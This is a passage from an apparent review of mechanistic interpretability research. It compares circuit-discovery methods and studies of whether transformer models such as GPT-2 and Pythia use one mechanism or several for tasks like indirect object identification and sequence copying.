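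Suppose, as an invented example, that a head can attend to ten tokens. "Mary" has a score of 4 and the other nine have scores of 0, so "Mary" gets 86% of the attention. Six signals make up its score, contributing 1.5, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the largest lowers its share to 58%, removing the next lowers it to 33%, and removing the third lowers it to 21%, which is below the threshold of 25%. The circuit therefore includes only those three signals.

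Suppose that in a second prompt the third and fourth signals contribute 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. ACC++ would keep the fourth signal and drop the third. The two circuits would then share two signals out of four, an overlap of 0.5, even though the signals contribute similar amounts to the head's attention to "Mary" in both prompts. A low overlap between individual circuits is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, and a consistent pattern across many prompts is much stronger evidence.

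ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the answer's score. It applies the same procedure to the token that receives the attention, then to every head that supplied a signal, and so on back towards the input. The result is a graph whose edges are signals.

This method avoids two problems with those described earlier. It needs no second, corrupted prompt, so components that do the same work in two prompts do not cancel out. It also needs no feature dictionary, because it takes its directions from the model's own weights. Its circuits are fairly small, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges on IOI in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 688 and 7,086 under the original ACC. A head can count as several nodes if it links several pairs of tokens. Removing the selected signals often changed the model's performance on IOI but barely changed the direction of the residual stream.

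The main gap is that ACC++ explains why heads attend to particular tokens but not how an MLP block computes its output. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Franco and colleagues found that an MLP block in Gemma 2 2B causes a later head to look for geographic associations. That head then moves "Austin" from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. This identifies a specific head, which an attribution graph does not. But the path they describe has no Texas step, and the method would miss one inside an MLP block.

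### Grouping 3,000 circuits

Franco and colleagues wrote 15 versions of the IOI sentence and put the two names in both orders. They generated 100 examples of each combination, or 3,000 in all, and traced them in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (a model of similar size from a suite built for research) and Gemma 2 2B.

In the answer-first order, which the paper calls ABBA, the name the model should produce comes before the other name, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the answer-second order, called BABA, it comes after, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Some of the 15 wordings differ by only a word or two, such as "give it to" and "give the ring to", while others replace the gift with an argument, after which one person "said to" the other.

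To compare circuits, the researchers listed the contents of each one at three levels of detail:

| Level | What counts as an item | Possible items in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Components | An attention head or MLP block | 156 |
| Edges | A connection from a component to a later head | 10,296 |
| Signals | An edge together with one of the later head's 64 directions | 658,944 |

The distance between two circuits was 1 minus their Jaccard overlap. A clustering algorithm started with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. The algorithm was not given the labels for wording or name order, so any match between its groups and those labels came from the circuits.

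A prompt family is a group of prompts with similar circuits. Each family's representative circuit is the one with the smallest total distance to the others in the family. It comes from a real prompt, so researchers can inspect it directly, whereas an average of many circuits might combine parts that never work together.

The families followed different properties of the prompt in each model. In GPT-2, the circuits split into two clear groups by name order. In Pythia, they grouped mainly by wording. Gemma's circuits separated only weakly by name order, and several of its groups included circuits for prompts that differed in both name order and wording.

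The February version of the paper also measured how similar the circuits were within each group. Each figure below is the average distance between circuits in the same group, divided by the average distance across all prompts. A value of 1 means circuits in the group are no more alike than circuits in general.

| Model | Prompts with the same name order | Prompts with the same wording |
|---|---|---|
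| GPT-2 small | 0.96 and 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 and 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

These differences are smaller than the word "family" suggests. In GPT-2, they imply that circuits for opposite name orders are about 6% further apart than circuits for the same order. Circuits for different wordings are about 7% further apart than circuits for the same wording. Wording therefore matters about as much as name order on this measure, although the groups follow name order more clearly.

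Small differences in distance can reflect large differences in overlap. If two circuits in the same family had an overlap of 0.15 and two from different families had an overlap of 0.10, their distances would be 0.85 and 0.90. The overlap within the family would be 50% larger than the overlap between families, even though the distances differ by only 6%. The families can therefore be real even if two members of the same family share few signals.

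### The two name orders in GPT-2

The detailed comparison is between two circuits, one from the Justin prompt and one from the Kelly prompt above, which represent GPT-2's two families. It focuses on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the name mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified. In both prompts, this head attends from the final "to" to the correct name and copies it, but the signals it receives differ between the two.

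In the Kelly prompt, four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling step described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends to the repeated "Jack" and writes the same feature at "to". Because the features at "Kelly" and "to" match, head 9.9 attends to "Kelly".

"Justin" is the first name in its pair, so this mark would not fit. Three early heads instead give it more general labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". At "to", head 8.6 writes a feature that the labelling step linked to parallel structures repeating something earlier. Head 9.9 then uses these broader cues about structure and position to find "Justin".

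Some difference is to be expected because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. When it processes "Justin", it has only the text "While Justin", which does not show that another name will follow. When it reaches "Kelly", it already has "Jack and", so it can mark the second name as part of a pair, but not the first. Pythia and Gemma also process text from left to right, so this limit cannot by itself explain why only GPT-2's circuits split so clearly by name order.

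The measurements support a difference at head 9.9 without relying on the labels. Franco and colleagues added up the signals reaching the head in each prompt and compared the totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was negative for the signals at the attending token and close to zero for those at the names. If the head had used the same channels with the signs reversed at both tokens, the score would have been the same, but both similarities should have been negative.

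Other heads show why counting shared components can be misleading:

| Head in the answer-first prompt | Head in the answer-second prompt | Incoming signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 5.9 | Nearly the same |
| 4.7 | 3.2 | Closely similar at the attending token |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | Different |

The signals suggest that head 9.9 is not shared and that heads 4.7 and 3.2 should not count as a difference, but a comparison by heads would give the opposite result in both cases. Only head 5.9 looks shared on both measures.

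The two circuits also overlap. In both prompts, the same five MLP blocks mark the correct name as a proper noun, which helps head 9.9 find it. In the Kelly prompt, one of these marks also feeds the heads that label Kelly as the second item, so the circuits use some of the same information in partly different ways.

The representative prompts differ in wording as well as name order, which weakens this comparison. One is a single sentence that begins with "While", and the other is two sentences and begins with "Then". The clustering of all 3,000 prompts shows that name order matters in GPT-2, but not that it explains every difference between these two circuits. Reversing the names while keeping the wording the same would be a cleaner test.

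In Pythia, it is easier to see why two circuits differ. The circuits for "working at the store" and "commuting to the station" are highly similar, and most heads receive the same signals in both. But the second sentence has an extra "to" before the one that introduces the recipient, so it needs an additional step, in which head 4.5 marks the later "to" as the one that leads into a noun phrase.

### The earlier finding that the IOI circuit is reused

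Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small but drew a different conclusion. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they tested the IOI circuit on prompts that it should not have been able to handle, because on Wang and colleagues' account it drops the name that occurs twice. They repeated the correct name as well by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence. In a second version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurred three times and "John" twice.

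GPT-2 still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". When the correct name occurred twice, the model preferred that name about 89% of the time. Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit for each of the two new kinds of prompt. They found that both circuits used all 26 heads of the original and differed from it only in having extra edges.

| | Original prompt | Correct name occurs twice | Correct name occurs three times |
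|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Edge overlap with the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Full model's preference for the correct name | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit's preference | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| New circuit's preference | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The preferences are differences between the logits of the two names. The extra edges carry information about the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect duplicates. The model therefore partly suppresses the right answer, so its preference for "Mary" weakens.

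The table also shows that the original circuit did better than the full model on the new prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation used in the test. Removing everything outside the circuit also removed the paths that signal that "Mary" was repeated, which left only "John" to suppress. A circuit's performance can therefore be misleading, because the test may remove a source of error that affects the full model, as it did here.

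This study began with the original circuit and first tried adding paths to it, which made it more likely to find reuse. But the researchers also tested the model's other heads, and none had a large enough direct effect on the answer to count as a new name mover, so the reuse of heads is well supported. The new circuits reproduced only about 77% of the model's preference, and they may leave out some of what the model did differently on these prompts.

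Name order mattered here too. When the correct name was repeated once, the model's preference for it averaged 2.83 if that name came first and 1.20 if it came second. Nainani and colleagues linked the difference to head 2.2, which attends more to whichever name appears first. The circuit therefore behaves differently in the two orders even though its heads stay the same.

Their findings are compatible with those of Franco and colleagues because the two studies compare circuits at different levels. One found that the heads stay the same when the prompt changes, and the other found that the same heads can receive different signals. The remaining disagreement is over whether different signals are enough to make a different circuit.

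### How distinct the families are

The evidence for separate families depends on comparing circuits in fine detail. When Franco and colleagues compared only heads and MLP blocks, circuits for different kinds of prompt looked much more alike. The groups became clearer when they compared edges and clearest when they compared signals. Different kinds of prompt may use the same components but send different signals between them, as the example of head 9.9 suggests. A finer measure may also count small variations as different items. For example, if a piece of information lies across two of a head's directions, ACC++ might select one direction in some prompts and the other in the rest.

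It is hard to judge how often one task has several circuits. On IOI, 66% of GPT-2's signals used a single direction, compared with 58% in Pythia and 46% in Gemma. Splitting signals by direction therefore suits GPT-2 best, and the families are also easiest to see there. A small, systematic difference in signal strength between the two name orders could explain those families, even if the model was doing much the same thing in both. Random variation could not, because it would not sort prompts by name order.

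Differences in circuit size may also explain some of the separation. In GPT-2, the average circuit contains 201 signals for answer-first prompts and 247 for answer-second prompts, so two circuits of these sizes can have an overlap of at most 0.81. The gap can be wider between wordings. Pythia's circuits average 61 nodes for one of the "said to" sentences and 108 for the "commuting to" sentence, which limits the overlap to about 0.56. These differences are real, but the clustering doesn't distinguish an added step from a change of method.

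The labels are less certain than the measurements. Franco and colleagues produced the labels by giving one language model passages in which a signal was strong and asking it for a short description. A second model then used the description to try to tell such passages from random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model judged that the description fit strong passages reliably more often than random ones. By this standard, in circuits for 100 IOI prompts per model, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

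Even an interpretable signal may have a vague description. The account of the two name orders depends on a contrast between "second item in a parallel pair" and broader phrases about parallel structures, but these descriptions could overlap in meaning. The paper calls the labels "suggestive rather than authoritative". The labelling process also favours signals that directly draw attention to a token over those that suppress its competitors. This is a particular problem for IOI because suppression is central to the best-known account of the task.

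The researchers did not run the circuit from one family on prompts from another, which is the most important gap in their work. If GPT-2's answer-first circuit also worked on answer-second prompts, the two circuits might be two descriptions of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues ran such tests on other tasks and found that circuits with different parts were often interchangeable.

Some evidence of this kind exists for IOI, although it does not concern name order. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao, compared circuits for variants of the task, such as sentences with two or three people. Among 21 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in three pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in four. The four pairs in which neither worked are the best support for separate mechanisms. In the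 14 one-way pairs, one circuit may contain the other plus some extra parts, which is closer to what Nainani and colleagues found.

### Families or unstable measurements

Circuits may also vary because the methods for finding them are unreliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that EAP-IG can give quite different circuits for the same task when the data or settings change. In the February version of their paper, Franco and colleagues replied that some of this instability may come from the model. If a task has several families of prompts, a method that averages over all of them will give a different circuit whenever the mix of families changes.

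Rai, Geva and Yao showed that averaging can hide this kind of variety. They built a dataset of half addition problems and half questions about which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for either task alone did poorly on the other, but a single circuit found on the mixture reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes, at least as much as the separate circuits did. The two separate circuits shared 28% of its edges, while 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. A good score for a task-wide circuit is therefore not evidence that the task has only one mechanism.

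Rai, Geva and Yao propose sorting prompts before looking for a circuit. Their method estimates how important every edge is for each prompt, groups prompts with similar results, and finds one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking how well each circuit works on the other groups. The method resembles that of Franco and colleagues, but uses edge attributions instead of traced attention.

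The view that each family of prompts has its own circuit answers only part of the criticism that circuits are unstable. It can explain why a new sample of prompts gives a new circuit, but not why the circuit changes when researchers keep the same prompts and alter the method's settings. ACC++ has fewer settings than most methods and doesn't depend on a choice of corrupted prompts, but it still has a threshold, and a signal close to that threshold can enter or leave the circuit after a minor change.

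A useful baseline would be the distance between circuits for prompts that differ only in their names, places and objects. The dataset suits this comparison because it has 100 prompts for every combination of wording and name order. The published averages do not provide the baseline, because the average for each wording combines both name orders and the average for each order combines all 15 wordings. The case for families would be considerably stronger if circuits within a single combination were much closer together than circuits from different families. If they were almost as far apart, most of the variation would come from the particular words or from the tracing method.

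## The view that different circuits carry out one mechanism

A search can return different circuits for two sets of prompts even if the model handles both in the same way. This can happen when several connections in the model do the same job. A search for a small circuit keeps only some of them, and which ones it keeps depends on minor details of the prompts or the search. On this view, researchers can't tell whether two circuits work differently just by comparing their parts. They have to run each circuit on the other's prompts and see whether it still does the task. Makou and colleagues did this for a task, varying only how common the words were.

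### How ACDC chooses edges

Makou and colleagues found their circuits with ACDC, an automated method that starts with the model's whole graph and tries to delete its edges one at a time, working back from the output. To test an edge, ACDC replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. ACDC deletes the edge if:

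divergence without the edge − divergence with the edge < threshold

ACDC doesn't restore deleted edges, so each decision affects the later ones. Suppose two edges carry the same signal to a head that needs only one of them, and the threshold is 0.001. Deleting the first edge raises the divergence by 0.0002, so ACDC removes it. The second edge is now the only source of the signal, and deleting it would raise the divergence by 0.3, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tried the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the other one. The sample of prompts can also change which edges ACDC keeps, because deleting an edge might raise the divergence by 0.0009 on one sample and 0.0011 on the next.

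In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which ACDC visits heads affects the circuits it finds. They shuffled that order within each layer of GPT-2, which does not change the model. On the IOI task, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges were in every circuit, while 608 were in at least one.

### Common and rare words

Makou and colleagues used a task called literal sequence copying. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model should output the target. The words have no connection in meaning or grammar, so the model has to find the earlier copy of the five words and repeat the word that followed it.

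The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and took all the words in a prompt from one band. A control condition drew on all four bands, with common words appearing more often. Every word was lowercase, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. The researchers made three separate sets of prompts for each of the five conditions. Running ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

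| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, they contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. From the edges alone, one could reasonably conclude that the models had partly separate circuits for rare and common words.

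A circuit worked almost as well on other bands as on its own, so the accuracy figures do not support that conclusion. Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure without a matching difference in what they do.

The circuits' overlap of 0.366 means that two circuits of equal size share 54% of their edges, while the overlap expected by chance for circuits this small is about 0.014. The other 46% made surprisingly little difference to how well the circuits worked. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits, but each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the other two as on its own.

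### The edges that circuits share

Makou and colleagues next sorted edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. The edges common to all five, which they call the universal core, retained 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The core shrinks in larger models, probably because those models have more interchangeable routes, so fewer edges appear in every circuit.

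A looser core, made up of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuits in every model above 70M parameters. Edges found in only one condition were mostly noise from the search. About 90% of them appeared in one of the three circuits for that condition, and about 1% appeared in all three.

The researchers also tested whether the edges outside the universal core helped one band in particular. They added a band's extra edges to the core and compared the gains in accuracy:

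transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands ÷ gain on the band the edges came from

The result was 81% in Pythia-70M and between 93% and 97% in the other models. Adding the same number of random edges gained only one to three percentage points. The test seems to have included edges that several bands share, although the paper describes the added edges as specific to one band. In every model, the gain on the original band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. If the test did include shared edges, it mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

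The averages also obscure one clear failure in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits for the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Results from a second task support their explanation. They extracted another 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was still at least 94%.

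### Swapping activations between bands

Circuits can transfer even if the model represents the two kinds of input differently. To test whether it does, Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model output the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time at the best layer, and the success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

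The swaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because in three of the five models the best layer was the last one, where the residual stream at the final position already largely encodes the answer. Any two prompts might pass the test at that layer, even if the model reached their answers in very different ways. The swaps show that rare and common words have compatible representations late in the model, but the transfer tests are better evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

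One difference between the bands did hold up. The models settled on an answer later when copying rare words than when copying common ones, even though the same circuits can copy both. The researchers applied the unembedding after every layer to track when the provisional answer settled. This happened 78–90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61–72% of the way through for common words.

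### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result also depends on how researchers run a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry values from the real prompt, and every other edge carries values from the corrupted one. Component-level evaluation, which the paper calls source-level, lets more edges carry values from the real prompt. If at least one of a head or MLP block's outgoing edges is selected, all of them carry those values.

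Suppose a head could send its output to 200 later components and ACDC selected three of those connections. An edge-level test would keep only those three, while a component-level test would keep all 200. Testing at the component level instead of the edge level raised the accuracy of the universal core from about 0.12 to about 0.97 in Pythia-1.4B, and by 0.22 in Pythia-70M.

Component-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete and two different circuits look the same. If two circuits contain the same heads but connect them differently, the test restores the missing connections in both and runs nearly the same subgraph twice. Researchers would then miss that the circuits' edges differed and that different sets of edges could perform the task. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies have used this kind of test, so good scores in those studies may partly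 come from edges outside the reported circuit.

### A control with two known routes

A test that never finds a difference would also produce these results, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. The model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt under the first rule, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table under the second. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used mainly attention heads for the first rule and MLP blocks for the second.

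In these models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule averaged 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when their circuits overlap this little, but two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

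Rai, Geva and Yao provide a less artificial example from a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it lists of eight objects in labelled boxes and asked what was in one of the boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. A circuit can therefore fail a transfer test in an ordinary pretrained model when the position of the answer changes.

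Their results also support the case against judging circuits by overlap. Across 136 pairs of task variants, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Lower overlap was some sign that neither circuit would transfer, but overlap could not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer.

### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues compared circuits that an ordinary search had found. Chen and colleagues instead searched for circuits that were as different as possible. Their method gives every edge a trainable score and keeps the edges with high scores. Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

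loss = task errors + circuit size + task performance of the edges left out + overlap with earlier circuits

Each term has its own weight. The circuits must also work with every other edge set to zero, a stricter condition than leaving corrupted values in place. The paper calls a circuit that meets this condition a "sheaf".

Researchers found two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 that always scored the correct name above the other one. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation also had high accuracy, with overlaps between 0.05 and 0.11.

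Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several competing mechanisms, all active in normal operation, whereas Makou and colleagues think their circuits are versions of one mechanism. The circuits' accuracy cannot show which conclusion is right, because two circuits can give the same answers by the same method or by different ones.

The two IOI circuits may also not be independent. When the researchers ran the model without the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the remaining edges in the model prevent the second circuit from working. Either way, the second circuit cannot take over when the first is missing.

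Their other results also show a common core. They ran the search 20 times on IOI and found 11 edges in all 20 circuits. This intersection is very small, as they say, but 20 independent circuits of this size would have no edge common to all of them. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy.

The low overlap also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. In IOI, they only have to rank two names correctly. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.064 when the goal was to rank the names correctly and 0.34 when it was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Far fewer circuits seem able to reproduce the model's full output than to rank two names.

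### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, and the smaller circuit still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit is a useful example because it is small enough that we can work out what it can do.

The second edge supplies only the head's values, the information it copies from each token. Its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, receive no information about the words, so the head must spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the scores of names it attends to. With even attention, it would lower the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's, leaving the other name ahead. The three edges probably solve the task by this kind of counting,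 without the steps that find the repeated name and direct attention away from it. If so, a circuit can be accurate and still leave out most of what the model normally does.

Removing the three edges from circuits that the researchers had already found lowered average accuracy on IOI to 52.3%, and a search that excluded these edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when the researchers split the prompts by name order and searched each half separately, they found small, accurate circuits without the edges. They take this as evidence that no core is indispensable. These circuits may instead have succeeded because splitting the prompts made the task easier. If the answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can choose that name without detecting which one repeats.

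### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a proof that accurate circuits with little overlap exist. In words, it assumes that:

- each edge adds its own contribution to the residual stream, and removing the edge removes only that contribution;
- a circuit's effect on the output scores is close to the sum of its edges' separate effects;
- the model's preferred answer always leads by some margin, and running only a circuit changes every score by less than half that margin;
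- two sets of edges exist that overlap little and have nearly equal total effects on every prompt.

The theorem concludes that both circuits give the same answers as the full model, but the third assumption already guarantees this. If "Mary" leads by 2 points and no score changes by as much as 1, "Mary" stays ahead. The fourth assumption provides two circuits that overlap little. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumptions, and the important question is whether they are true of real models.

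The paper's appendix gives a counting argument for the fourth assumption. It divides the possible effects on the scores into small bins. If there are more possible circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin and so have nearly equal effects. If a bin holds enough circuits, some of them must also overlap little. This goes beyond the premise, but it shows only that the circuits have similar effects, and they could all be equally bad at the task.

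In the paper's formula, each added prompt also at least doubles the number of bins. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges and therefore at most 2^156 circuits, so the guarantee cannot apply to 156 prompts or more. A more detailed graph would raise this limit. Real circuits may still coincide beyond it, because their effects on similar prompts are related. The proof does not show that they do, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

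### Small networks and backup heads

The problem is easier to study in networks small enough for researchers to check every possible explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks trained on logical functions. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, a single network could have several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. This problem is called non-identifiability because the evidence cannot identify one explanation as correct. These networks were much simpler than language models, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in practice.

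Another source of ambiguity is that language models can compensate for damage, as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes this behaviour more generally. When an important head or layer is removed, another takes over its role. A search that deletes edges can therefore discard an edge that the model normally uses, because a backup compensates for its removal.

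Chen and colleagues argue that backups cannot explain their results because the circuits are active in normal operation. But they tested each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, and a part that works in that setting may do little when the whole model is running. Ruling out backups would require measuring what each circuit contributes while the rest of the model is intact.

### Word frequency and name order

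None of this rules out prompt families like the ones Franco and colleagues found in IOI. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying task's structure unchanged, because the target is always the sixth word and the rule for finding it is the same. Reversing the names in an IOI sentence, however, changes which comes first, and so what information the model has at each name. A model could easily have one mechanism for words of every frequency but separate mechanisms for the two name orders.

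Makou and colleagues make a similar distinction and limit their claims accordingly. They did not test whether circuits specialise at particular token positions or in the features inside a component. The lack of a test for features matters most for IOI, because the reported difference is in the signals that head 9.9 receives. An edge can carry many different signals, so two circuits could have the same edges and pass every transfer test even if the head used different information in each.

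*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) provides separate evidence that name order matters in GPT-2 small. It used features from sparse autoencoders to compare the circuits for sentences that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first. The features largely matched the known attention heads, but the paper describes subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders. This comparison avoids the changes in wording that complicate the one by Franco and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the differences affect how well each circuit would work for the other name order.

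A model can also keep the same mechanism when the structure of the prompt changes. Makou and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on prompts without the ten words that had separated the two copies of the sequence. The new circuits had an overlap of 0.54 with the originals, and transfer efficiency was 97%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier work on IOI and related tasks that researchers should not assume that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting.

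### An experiment that could decide

To settle the question for name order, researchers could compare sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with versions that reverse the first two names, which leaves the answer, "Mary", unchanged. They would extract several circuits for each order, keep the edges that recur, and run each resulting circuit on prompts in the other order with only those edges intact. Edges would have to be specific to a role in the sentence, such as the repeated name. Otherwise, an edge that the model uses at different names in the two orders would count as shared. The search should also include some prompts in the other order, or the corrupted prompts should remove information about position, so that a circuit can't succeed by always choosing the first name.

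Rai, Geva and Yao have done part of this. They varied IOI sentences in several ways, including name order, and ran each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. But their IOI totals combine name order with other changes, such as adding a third person, so they do not show whether the circuits for the two orders transferred. Even transfer would not establish that the orders share a mechanism, because a circuit could also work on both by containing the parts for each.

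Exchanging signals could separate these possibilities. Researchers would run an answer-second sentence, record what head 9.9 receives at the final "to", and insert it into the answer-first sentence. "Mary" is now the first name and "John" the second, so there are three informative outcomes:

| Where head 9.9 attends after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Still to "Mary" | The signal identifies the right name in the same way in both orders |
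| To "John" | Both orders use one mechanism in which the signal specifies a position |
| To neither name | The two orders use different signals that do not work together |

The last outcome could also mean that the swap damaged the model, so researchers would need to repeat the swap between sentences with the same name order. Swapping the signals at the names as well would show whether the two halves of each match belong together.

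Wang and colleagues did something similar in their original IOI study by replacing the output of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads. They found that this output carries information about which name repeats and where that name first appeared, and that position has the larger effect. This favours the second outcome. The results of Franco and colleagues count against the first outcome, because the signals that head 9.9 receives at the final "to" differ markedly between the two name orders. However, they compared the signals without exchanging them. No published study appears to have combined edge-level transfer with an exchange of signals for the two name orders.

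## The view that shared components serve every task

The circuits for two prompts can share attention heads and MLP blocks because the model handles both prompts in the same way, or because it needs those components for nearly every task. Studies of a single task cannot separate these explanations, since every prompt requires both the task's own steps and the general ones. In early comparisons between tasks, researchers took overlap as evidence of a common procedure. More recent work has found that much of the overlap extends to largely unrelated tasks.

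### Overlap as a sign of a common procedure

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification (IOI) with a task about coloured objects. A prompt for the second task lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. These prompts are worded very differently from those in IOI, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several earlier words and copy it. The researchers traced which heads in GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, affected the answer and which earlier heads affected those.

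Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word (a name in IOI, the object in the question in the coloured-objects task) and end with mover heads that copy a word to the output. They differ in the middle, where IOI uses three inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the coloured-objects task, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the mover heads towards its colour. Of the 32 heads that appear in at least one of the circuits, 25 appear in both, an overlap of 0.78.

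Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to repair the circuit for the colour task. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and gave the mover heads no useful signal. The researchers forced the inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. With both changes, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

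The higher accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong when they changed the heads, and the negative mover head would lower those colours' scores in any task. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is more informative. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in IOI. The inhibition heads therefore affect the mover heads in much the same way in both tasks, even though the model uses this link poorly in the colour task.

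The overlap was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads in both tasks, so the procedure could be similar even though the most important heads were different.

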